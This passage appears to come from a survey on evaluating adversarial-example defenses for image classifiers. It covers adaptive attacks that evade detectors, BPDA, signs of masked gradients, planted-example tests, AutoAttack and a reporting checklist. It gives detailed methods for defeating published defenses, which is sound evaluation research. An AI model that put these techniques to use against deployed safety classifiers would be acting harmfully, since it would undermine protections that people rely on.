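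$$\mathcal{L}(f, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x'),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector matters. The method assumes that some value of $\lambda$ balances the two goals, and that the same value works from the first step to the last.

There may be no such value. Suppose the attack can reach only the three candidates below. It selects the one with the highest combined score, which is the wrong label's lead minus $\lambda$ times the detector's score.

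| Candidate | Wrong label's lead | Detector's score | Result on the full defense | Combined score, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | Rejected | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −1 | Attack succeeds | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −4 | Correct label | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The attack selects A for any weight below 1.4 and C for any weight above it, so it never selects B, the only candidate that works. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls this perturbation waste. Candidate A uses too much of the permitted change to fool the classifier, and candidate C uses too much to evade the detector.

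A recent defense shows how much the weight can matter in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, protect CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They edit one layer so that attacked pictures produce a large response $p(x)$ in a direction they have chosen. If the response reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system adjusts the picture slightly to undo the attack and then labels it. Every picture gets a label, so ordinary robust accuracy applies. Their adaptive attack maximizes

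$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) - \beta\,\max(p(x') - \tau,\, 0),$$

where CE is the usual classification loss and $\beta$ is the weight. The penalty disappears once the response is below the threshold, which prevents waste on the detector's side. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, after 10 steps.

| Weight β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the defense | 39.6 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 34.7 |
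| Without the defense | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Accuracy falls as the weight rises to 0.1, then rises by 7.5 points when the weight reaches 1. At a weight of 1, the attack prioritizes suppressing the response so heavily that it sometimes fails to change the label, leaving 2.6% accuracy even on the undefended model (bottom row). This may explain the rise. An evaluator who tried only a weight of 1 would conclude that targeting the detector lowers accuracy by about 5 points, although it can lower accuracy by at least 12.

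The evaluator therefore has to sweep the weight over several orders of magnitude and report the lowest accuracy. The 27.2% figure probably still overestimates this defense's accuracy under attack. The weights tested are a factor of ten apart, so a weight between them may produce a stronger attack, and different images may need different weights. The loss also has no term for the adjustment that follows detection. An attack could run that adjustment in the forward pass and approximate its derivative, as attacks on purifiers do.

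The result also casts doubt on other figures for the same defense. Wang and colleagues report between 34.6% and 42.4% accuracy on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, using attacks whose objectives do not include the probe. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so if the test pictures were the same, accuracy at 4/255 can't exceed the 27.2% found at 1/255. Their headline average of 52.3% over 16 datasets also comes from PGD without the detector term.

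### Matching the features of an ordinary picture

Feature matching avoids the weight. The attacker picks an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and changes $x$ until the network's internal values are close to those for $x_t$. If a detector depends only on those values and the match is close enough, it should accept the altered picture as readily as it accepts $x_t$, and the classifier should give both the same label.

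Tramèr and colleagues used this method against "The Odds are Odd", a detector that adds random noise to a picture and examines how the logits change. Its designers assumed that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. Let $m_i(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted label $y$ over another label $i$. For every such $i$, the detector computes how much of the lead noise destroys on average,

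$$D_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right],$$

and rejects the picture if any of these differences is too large.

An ordinary picture might have a lead of 8 without noise and 7.5 with it, a difference of 0.5. PGD tends to produce extreme confidence, perhaps a lead of 30 that noise cuts to 10, a difference of 20. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, so its picture might have a lead of 0.1 that noise turns into a deficit of 5, a difference of 5.1. The detector would catch both attacks, the first because it produces too much confidence and the second because it produces too little. The designers had also combined PGD with EOT, which made the label stable but left the confidence abnormal.

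"The Odds are Odd" flags an input if adding noise changes the gaps between its logits in an unusual way, and claims to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to minimize $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the logits of the adversarial image $x'$ and those of a clean image $x_t$ from another class. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Matching the logits makes the gaps normal without noise but does not control how noise changes them, which can explain the remaining detections. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over random noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught nothing, so accuracy was 0%. The paper's own evaluation had averaged over the same kind of noise, but with the wrong objective.

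Feature matching works only if the attacker can reach another class's internal values within the perturbation limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that this is hard for adversarially trained networks, and expect the attack to fail if the detector protects such a network. A close match in one layer also doesn't help the attacker evade a detector that examines other layers or the pixels.

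### Keeping the two gradients apart

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways to pursue both goals without weighting them against each other. Selective gradient descent uses only one gradient at each step. If the classifier does not return the target label, the attack takes a step to fool it. If the classifier does return that label, the attack takes a step to lower the detector's score instead of making the misclassification more confident.

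Selective steps assume that progress on one goal will mostly survive a step toward the other. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the one before. The orthogonal version removes the part of the step that causes this conflict. With $a$ as the gradient to follow and $b$ as the other gradient, it uses

$$a^{\perp} = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

For $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (-1, 1)$, the result is $(1.5, 1.5)$. A small step in this direction still helps with the first goal, and because the direction is orthogonal to $b$, the second score stays almost the same. If the gradients are exactly opposite, the result is zero and the attack stops. Replacing the result with its sign, as PGD usually does under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, would generally mean it is no longer orthogonal to $b$.

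Anyone who implements the method should check the projection formula, because Bryniarski and colleagues print it with the roles of the two gradients reversed. In the usual notation, the printed version would only rescale or flip the gradient being followed, although their text describes the intended version. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which proposes training detectors against attacks of this kind, repeats the reversed formula.

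Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with each detector set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures. Each of their attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Detector | Basis for rejection | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Internal values typical of patterns planted in training to lure attacks | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
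| Dense Layer Analysis | A second network's reading of the classifier's internal values | At most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that receives a transformed picture | At most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| SPAM | Statistics of differences between neighboring pixels | 3 | Not run | 98.8 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.031$, each method succeeded on at least 99.6% of attempts in every case tested. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the better method for each detector succeeded on 44% to 93% of attempts, even with thresholds strict enough to reject half of all ordinary pictures. For SPAM, the evaluators replaced the designers' original detector with a small network trained on the pixel statistics, so that result is about the statistics more than the exact published system.

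Against Dense Layer Analysis, the orthogonal version succeeded less than half as often as the simpler selective version. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the gradients conflicted so strongly that little of the step remained after the projection. An evaluator should run both versions, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly to new defenses.

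Separating an attack's goals also doesn't help if the goals are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense with an adversarially trained detector for each label. A classifier proposes a label, and that label's detector accepts or rejects the picture. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong labels' detectors. But if the classifier returns "cat", only the cat detector can reject the picture, so raising the dog detector's score doesn't help.

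For each wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues changed the picture until the classifier slightly favored that label, then raised only that label's detector score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defense picks the label with the highest detector score, and a similar attack reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so these detectors seem to have some real robustness, though 37% is less than adversarial training achieves without detectors.

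### Weakest part first, or all parts together

Some defenses combine several tests, networks or random steps. An evaluator can put all of them into a joint loss, or start with the part that is easiest to fool and then adjust the attack to get past any part that still blocks it. A joint loss suits parts that contribute smoothly to one answer, such as networks whose probabilities the attack can average. It works less well when each part can reject an image on its own, because the attack can waste its permitted change on each extra term. Starting with the easiest part assumes that later adjustments won't stop the attack from fooling that part.

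Both approaches have been tried on the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", which applies two tests. The predicted probabilities for a picture must stay nearly the same when the detector adds random noise to it, and a gradient attack must be able to change the picture's label within a set number of steps. The noise test catches adversarial examples that lie close to the decision boundary, and the step test catches those with unusually high confidence. The designers believed that ordinary pictures pass both tests and that no adversarial example can pass both.

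The designers' adaptive attack used a joint loss with four terms, two of which had no usable derivative and needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term, which fools the classifier, dominated the others. They also found that the designers' PGD code did not take the sign of the gradient. Because a confident classifier can have gradients of $10^{-5}$ or less, the attack hardly moved the input. In one of the designers' tests at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another, whereas the two rates normally differ by a few points. The detector's second test used the same code to count steps, so the count was a poor measure of distance to the boundary.

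Tramèr and colleagues dealt with the classifier first. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get an adversarial example $x'$ with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Every point on this line is within the perturbation limit, because the change is only $\alpha$ times as large. If a point passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, the attack moved closer. If it failed the noise test but was close enough to the boundary, the attack moved away. If it failed both tests, the attack started again with a new adversarial example. A search over 1,000 evenly spaced points sometimes missed the narrow range that passed both tests, but repeated halving found it. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

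Athalye and colleagues cite He, Wei and colleagues (2017) for the finding that an ensemble of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. An attacker who knows the detectors looks for pictures that all of them miss, so the detectors' mistakes are not independent. If they were, three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would all miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time.

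Adding tests can make detection worse. "The Odds are Odd" has a version with ten sources of noise, which needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one picture. Each added source is another chance to reject an ordinary picture by mistake, so keeping the total false-alarm rate fixed requires looser individual thresholds. Under the plain logit-matching attack, this version caught 10% of the adversarial examples, compared with 17% for the version with one source.

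Attacking one part alone can also show where a combined defense gets its robustness. ME-Net, the pixel-discarding defense, uses a classifier trained on reconstructed images. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the designers' BPDA attack left 35% accuracy, and averaging over 40 random masks per step lowered it to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier without the preprocessing and could not get its accuracy below 10%, although its training had included no adversarial examples. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on reconstructed images rather than from discarding pixels at inference time.

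## Checking that the attack was strong enough

High accuracy after an attack can mean that the defense is robust or that the attack handled a component badly. The easiest way to tell which is to check the existing results for patterns that should not occur when an attack is working.

### Five signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest an attack was too weak. One is a single-step attack that fools the network more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack such as PGD can reach every image that a single step can reach, and it can also correct its direction. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. If the loss doesn't move mostly in the attacker's favor, a smaller step size may help.

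Another sign that a white-box attack is too weak is that a black-box attack beats it. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so it should do worse only if it uses its extra knowledge badly, as happened in the designers' tests of thermometer encoding. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can be better on average and still fail on images where a black-box attack succeeds. They also suggest transferring adversarial examples from the undefended base network, which amounts to removing every defensive component from the attack.

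The third sign is that the attack still fails when it may change the picture without limit. With no limit, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy should reach zero. High accuracy is also impossible under some large but finite limits. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median $\ell_2$ distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that attackers typically need a change larger than 9 must be wrong.

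Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack such as PGD misses. If the loss is roughly linear near the picture and depends equally on all $n$ pixel values, moving each value in its best direction changes the loss about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as moving each one up or down at random. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the ratio is about 55. Even the best of 100,000 random tries would achieve about 8% of the gradient's effect. If random search succeeds where PGD fails, the problem is almost certainly the gradient.

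The last sign of a weak attack is a success rate that doesn't rise with the perturbation limit. A larger limit permits every image that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't increase with the limit. Sabre's results broke this rule because its accuracy was higher under attack than without one. Accuracy can stay flat over a short range of limits, but a long flat stretch is suspicious because accuracy must eventually reach zero.

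These signs can expose a weak attack, but their absence doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the signs may not detect every case of masked gradients. The signs are especially likely to miss a problem when every attack in the comparison mishandles the defensive component in the same way. Randomized defenses can also hide the second sign by weakening gradient-free attacks.

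### Watching the attack while it runs

RobustBench automates part of this comparison by flagging a model when the gradient-free Square attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, consider this flag unreliable because gradient-free attacks take a lot of computation and can also fail, for different reasons. They inspect the gradient attack directly by computing six indicators for each image.

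| Indicator | What triggers it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA, or a loss on the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply around the picture | Averaging over random draws or noise |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Returning the best image found |
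| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The candidate fools the surrogate but not the full defense | A surrogate and loss that include the missing component |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | A different loss |

To detect unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues measure the loss $L_0$ at the picture and the losses $L_i$ at $s = 100$ random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001. They then compute

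$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

and flag the picture if $V(x)$ is at least 10%. To detect incomplete optimization, they record the best loss found so far at every step. They flag the attack if its last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.

Silent success, in which an attack finds an image that fools the network but doesn't return it, came from faults in widely used software. In four popular attack libraries, PGD returned its last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. AutoAttack has a related problem when evaluators run it on a surrogate. If it can't fool the surrogate, it returns the original image and discards candidates that might have fooled the full defense.

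Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defenses and two controls, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using 100 test images for each. All seven defenses triggered at least one indicator under their original attacks, and neither control triggered any. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the researchers corrected the attacks.

| Defense | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Before | After |
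|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradient, unconstrained failure | 95 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32 | 0 |
| Ensemble of deliberately different networks | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48 | 0 |
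| One test from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradient, then transfer failure | 74 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that adds a "reject" label | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75 | 3 |

These results show that the indicators can detect flawed evaluations. Pintor and colleagues chose defenses whose original evaluations they knew to be wrong, so the results don't measure how common such flaws are.

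The original attack on JPEG compression left out the compression step, and many of its candidates fooled the surrogate but not the full defense. Pintor and colleagues restored the compression using BPDA and also made the attack seek more confident errors, so the drop in accuracy to 1% can't be attributed to BPDA alone. For k-winners-take-all, two indicators were still active when accuracy had fallen to 9%. Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% using up to ten times as many noisy copies per step, which suggests that the warning was justified.

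The choice of loss also made a large difference in the experiments. AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, comes with two losses. On the distilled network, the first loss left 99% accuracy and the second left 0%. The second loss was the weaker one on the test from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", where it left 68% accuracy, compared with 3% for the first.

Pintor and colleagues then attacked six more published models with AutoPGD. Each triggered unconstrained failure on two to ten of the ten images checked, and the researchers called these evaluations unreliable. This is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that accuracy at 8/255 is lower than reported, because an attack may get stuck far from the original picture and still search well close to it.

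### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can also test the attack on a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) change the defended network so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example.

For each picture, the test draws 999 random variants from inside the perturbation limit and one from its boundary, where every pixel value has moved by the full $\varepsilon$. It feeds all of these through the defended network up to its last layer, and trains a new last layer with only two labels. This layer must give one label to the original and the 999 variants, and the other label to the boundary picture. If it can't separate them perfectly, the test skips that picture. Otherwise, the boundary picture is an adversarial example for the new network. The test then runs the evaluator's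 original attack on this network. The score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and a pass requires at least 0.95.

The test keeps the filters and inner layers, so a component that blocks the gradient in the original defense also blocks it in the test. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's weights to match the range of the original logits, because very large logits can themselves make an attack fail, as they did in defensive distillation.

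A planted example is a useful test only if it is hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random attack for comparison, and make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example. They tried three attacks on one defense, leaving it with 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still found an adversarial example every time. Even a good attack can fail if the test is too hard, so they recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if the random attack still does much worse.

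Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted picture is one that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version plants a picture that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find a picture that the detector would normally reject. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

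Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 failed. All 13 evaluations were flawed, including the two that passed, so the result measures how often the test detects a weak evaluation. It doesn't estimate how common weak evaluations are in the literature.

Two of the failures led to new breaks. The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' training method found the planted example for only 4% of the pictures. Its code let the batch normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network, keep updating their statistics, so the network changed while the attack ran. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second break was of Yang and colleagues' detector. The original attack ignored the detector and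 scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack with feature matching scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two of the flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. The attack used to evaluate EMPIR moved each picture away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so if the network had already misclassified a picture, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its two-label network classifies every original picture correctly. For the other defense, the test was too easy, since random search found more than 75% of the planted examples.

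A low score on the test doesn't prove that the measured accuracy is far too high. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had already broken the defenses they targeted. The test may also work poorly for some purifiers. If a purifier erased the difference between the planted picture and the others, the new last layer couldn't separate them, and the evaluator would have to skip many pictures.

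Carlini and colleagues had suggested simpler checks based on the same idea. An evaluator can weaken a component until it shouldn't protect the network, for example by using a single fixed random draw, and confirm that the attack succeeds. The evaluator can then restore the component gradually to see when the attack starts to fail. Designers also change networks to offset a component's side effects, and an evaluator can attack a network that has those changes but no defense. If that network seems robust, something other than the defense is interfering with the attack.

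### Combining treatments for each image

Even an attack that passes these tests may fail on images where an attack that treats the defensive component differently would have succeeded. Suppose an evaluator attacks a filtered network on ten test images, treating the filter in three different ways and testing every candidate image against the full defense.

| Treatment of the filter | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
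|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Identity substitution | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 50% |
| Removal | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The best single treatment leaves 50%, but only images 9 and 10 survive all three. An attacker can try every treatment on each image and keep whichever works, so 20% is the figure to report. If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when the defense still labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, then

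$$\operatorname*{mean}_x\;\min_a\; s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a\;\operatorname*{mean}_x\; s_a(x).$$

The left side is the combined accuracy, and the right side is the accuracy under the best single attack. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often very close in practice, but they were further apart for the spiking network that Schmolli and colleagues attacked with 19 stand-ins.

The table of individual images also helps diagnose the attacks. Identity substitution does better than removal on average, as expected of an attack that runs the filter. But only the attack that ignored the filter succeeded on images 7 and 8, so the two attacks that included it still have a weakness that can't be seen in the averages.

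If the defense is randomized, trying a candidate from each treatment also gives the attack several chances to succeed by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of random draws to choose the most promising candidate and a new set to score only that candidate.

### What the component contributes

The robust accuracy of a full defense doesn't show how much of it comes from the component. The component's contribution is

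$$C = A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{base}},$$

where $A_{\text{full}}$ is the robust accuracy of the full defense and $A_{\text{base}}$ is that of the base network. Since neither value is known exactly, the evaluator estimates each with the strongest attack available for that system, at the same limit and on the same images.

Using one attack on both systems looks fairer, but it usually isn't. Each measured accuracy exceeds the true one by a gap that depends on how well the attack suits the system. If these gaps are $G_{\text{full}}$ and $G_{\text{base}}$, the measured contribution is

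$$\hat{C} = C + G_{\text{full}} - G_{\text{base}}.$$

The same attack can overestimate robustness by different amounts on different models. Standard PGD may work almost perfectly on the base network but fail on the full defense because a component masks the gradient. The whole overestimate is then attributed to that component, as happened with SODEF under the adjoint method.

An attack designed for the component may also be too weak against the network without it, because part of its effort goes to defeating an absent component. This happened with the attack on the CLIP defense when its detector term had a high weight. Such an attack makes the base network look more robust than it is, and the component less useful than it is.

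Both measured accuracies are upper bounds, so the difference between them is generally neither an upper nor a lower bound on the component's true contribution. If an attack reduces the base network to 0%, however, that network's measured accuracy is exact, and the measured contribution is an upper bound on the true one. With an adversarially trained base network, some uncertainty remains in both accuracies.

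The evaluator must also choose which network to use as the base. Designers often retrain the classifier to work with the component, and a network trained on reconstructed or encoded images may do badly on ordinary ones, or not run on them at all. Comparing the full defense with that network alone would exaggerate the component's value. A fairer base is a classifier trained separately without the component, using the same data and the same adversarial training.

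### BPDA as a routine test

BPDA is now familiar enough that some researchers run it on networks with no component that obviously needs it. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to adversarial training that reduces correlations between a network's weights. The change affects only training and adds no filter or detector when the network runs. The paper still reports a 20-step BPDA attack as a further test of robustness, but it explains BPDA only in general terms and doesn't name the part that was replaced or the function that was used.

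The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 for the same type of network, with and without their method.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With S2O |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 83.65 |
| BPDA, 20 steps | 75.62 | 78.87 |
| Transferred one-step attack | 64.32 | 65.63 |
| Transferred PGD, 20 steps | 62.63 | 63.87 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.77 | 55.11 |
| AutoAttack | 47.1 | 48.3 |

BPDA was by far the weakest attack, weaker even than a single step computed on a different network. If it had replaced nothing, it would have been ordinary PGD and should have left about 55% accuracy with S2O, not 78.87%. The extra 24 points must come from an unsuitable replacement or some other difference in the attack. Jin and colleagues conclude that S2O improves robustness "even under BPDA evaluation", but this result is very weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can use PGD. The 1.2-point gain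 under AutoAttack is better evidence for their method, and it is much smaller than the 3.25-point gain under BPDA.

Räber and colleagues' results for Hyperprior show that BPDA can still be worth trying on a differentiable network. But the evaluator must identify a component whose gradient is poor, choose a stand-in for it, and check that accuracy falls. If accuracy is higher under BPDA than under plain PGD, the evaluator has learned only that the stand-in is worse than the real derivative.

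Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, describe their substitution much more fully. Their system looks for defects by comparing each patch of a picture with the nearest patch in a small collection of normal pictures. Small changes to the picture can switch which patch is nearest, which makes the gradient too noisy for PGD. They therefore trained a three-layer network to predict the distance to the nearest patch, and used its gradient in the attack. Readers can see from this description that the network may be less accurate for the altered patches the attack produces, because it learned from normal pictures.

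### Errors that make a defense look worse

Errors that overstate an attack's success are less common in the literature on broken defenses, but they can discredit a useful component. The most direct one is to score candidates on the surrogate instead of the full defense. When Pintor and colleagues built examples with AutoPGD on a network without JPEG compression, the full defense kept 51% or 70% accuracy, depending on the loss. Many of the failed candidates had fooled the surrogate, so an evaluator who scored them there would have reported a much lower accuracy than the attack achieved against the full defense. That accuracy might have happened to be closer to the 1% that a better attack later reached.

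An attack can also exceed the threat model without the evaluator noticing. Many networks first divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If the attack works on these rescaled values, the evaluator has to divide the perturbation limit by the same number, as Khan and Krawczyk did. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the original scale becomes 32/255. An evaluator who applies 32/255 to the original pixels gives the attacker four times the permitted change. Another attack may respect the limit but push a pixel value below 0 or above 1, which no ordinary image file can store.

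Athalye and colleagues note that attackers can often easily find changes that break the stated rules even though they are too small to see. An evaluator also breaks the rules by giving the attacker the random draws used for scoring, or by counting the best of many tries against a defense that promises only single-query accuracy.

A faulty copy of the defense can cause the same kind of error. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Before attacking a rebuilt defense, an evaluator should confirm that it matches the published accuracy both without an attack and under the designers' own attack. A separate scoring program can prevent most of the other errors. It loads the saved adversarial images, checks their range and distance from the originals, and runs the complete defense on them.

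### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues describe their 2019 checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected that some useless defenses would satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest defenses then known did not. They also preferred a short table of varied, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of similar attacks. The list below draws on theirs and on the later tests, with additions for defensive components. An evaluation should report:

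- the distance measure, the perturbation limit, the scale of the pixel values, and what the attacker knows;
- accuracy without an attack, and for a detector, the threshold and the share of ordinary pictures it rejects;
- the position of each component, whether the attack kept, replaced, removed or went around it, and why;
- the exact stand-in for any replaced component, and whether the attack used it in one pass or both;
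- the loss, step size, restarts, number of steps and number of random draws, with evidence that doubling the steps changes little;
- accuracy at a range of limits, up to one at which it reaches zero;
- an image-by-image comparison of the main attack with one-step, transfer, gradient-free and random attacks;
- the score on a planted-example test next to that of random search, and any failure indicators still active;
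- how many candidates fooled the surrogate, and how many of those fooled the full defense;
- accuracy under each treatment, and the combined accuracy when any treatment may succeed;
- the component's contribution, with the strongest attack found for the full defense and for the base network;
- the number of test images, whether the figures include images misclassified before the attack, and the rule for counting success when outputs are random;
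- the code and trained weights, with a simple command that runs the complete defense on saved images.

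## Automating the choice of what to remove or replace

Failure indicators and planted examples can show that an attack is weak, but the evaluator still has to work out which component is responsible and what to do about it. That takes time and experience, so several groups have tried to automate it. The oldest approach avoids the choice by running the same attacks on every network.

### What AutoAttack runs

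AutoAttack consists of four attacks in a fixed order, and each attack works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when the loss stops improving. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other aims at the most likely wrong labels in turn, using the difference of logits ratio. For a correct label $y$ and a target label $t$, this loss is

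$$L = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally and the loss stays the same. The large logits that hid the gradient of distilled networks therefore cause no difficulty here. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth is Square, the random search.

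Apart from that loss, every version of AutoAttack uses the network as given, without deleting layers or changing derivatives. If a rounding filter makes the gradient zero, the first three attacks fail and only Square can make progress. A version for randomized defenses averages gradients over several draws, but the evaluator has to select it.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, dealt with this limit by restricting the defenses that their leaderboard accepts. The 2021 paper describes more than 120 evaluations, nearly all based on AutoAttack, and gives three conditions for entry:

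- The network's gradient with respect to the input must generally not be zero. Without a gradient, an evaluator needs gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardize.
- The network must give the same output every time it receives the same input. Averaging over random draws is sometimes not enough, and robust accuracy has a different meaning when the answer varies.
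- The network must not run an optimization loop on each input, because differentiating through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

These conditions exclude JPEG compression, random resizing, Defense-GAN, DiffPure and most other components that need an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, the leaderboard mostly compares training methods, and designers of new filters can't use it.

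The conditions also admit some defenses with masked gradients. A k-winners-take-all network is deterministic, has no loop and has a non-zero gradient, but the gradient is misleading. Its AutoAttack results showed the pattern that triggers the leaderboard's warning flag. Restarting Square 30 times instead of running it once then reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network to 0.16% with an attack built for the defense.

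### Which parts of AutoAttack matter

*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each of the four attacks contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, three adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and one sparse network that relies on masked gradients. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the network at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, without random starting points or averaging. The last column counts forward and backward passes per image on the first network.

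| Attacks run so far | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | Masked network | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 | 196 |
| + PGD with logit ratio | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 3,290 |
| + Square | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 6,683 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square together succeeded on one additional image but used nearly four fifths of the computation. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra attacks are not worth the computation for networks without masked gradients. But an evaluator usually doesn't know beforehand whether a network has masked gradients, and Square is the attack in the package that can reveal them. Dropping FAB looks safer, since it added nothing on the network with masked gradients either, though one such network is weak evidence.

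Averaging over random draws changed the results very little. RobustBench accepts only deterministic networks, so this result is not evidence about randomized defenses.

### How Adaptive AutoAttack searches

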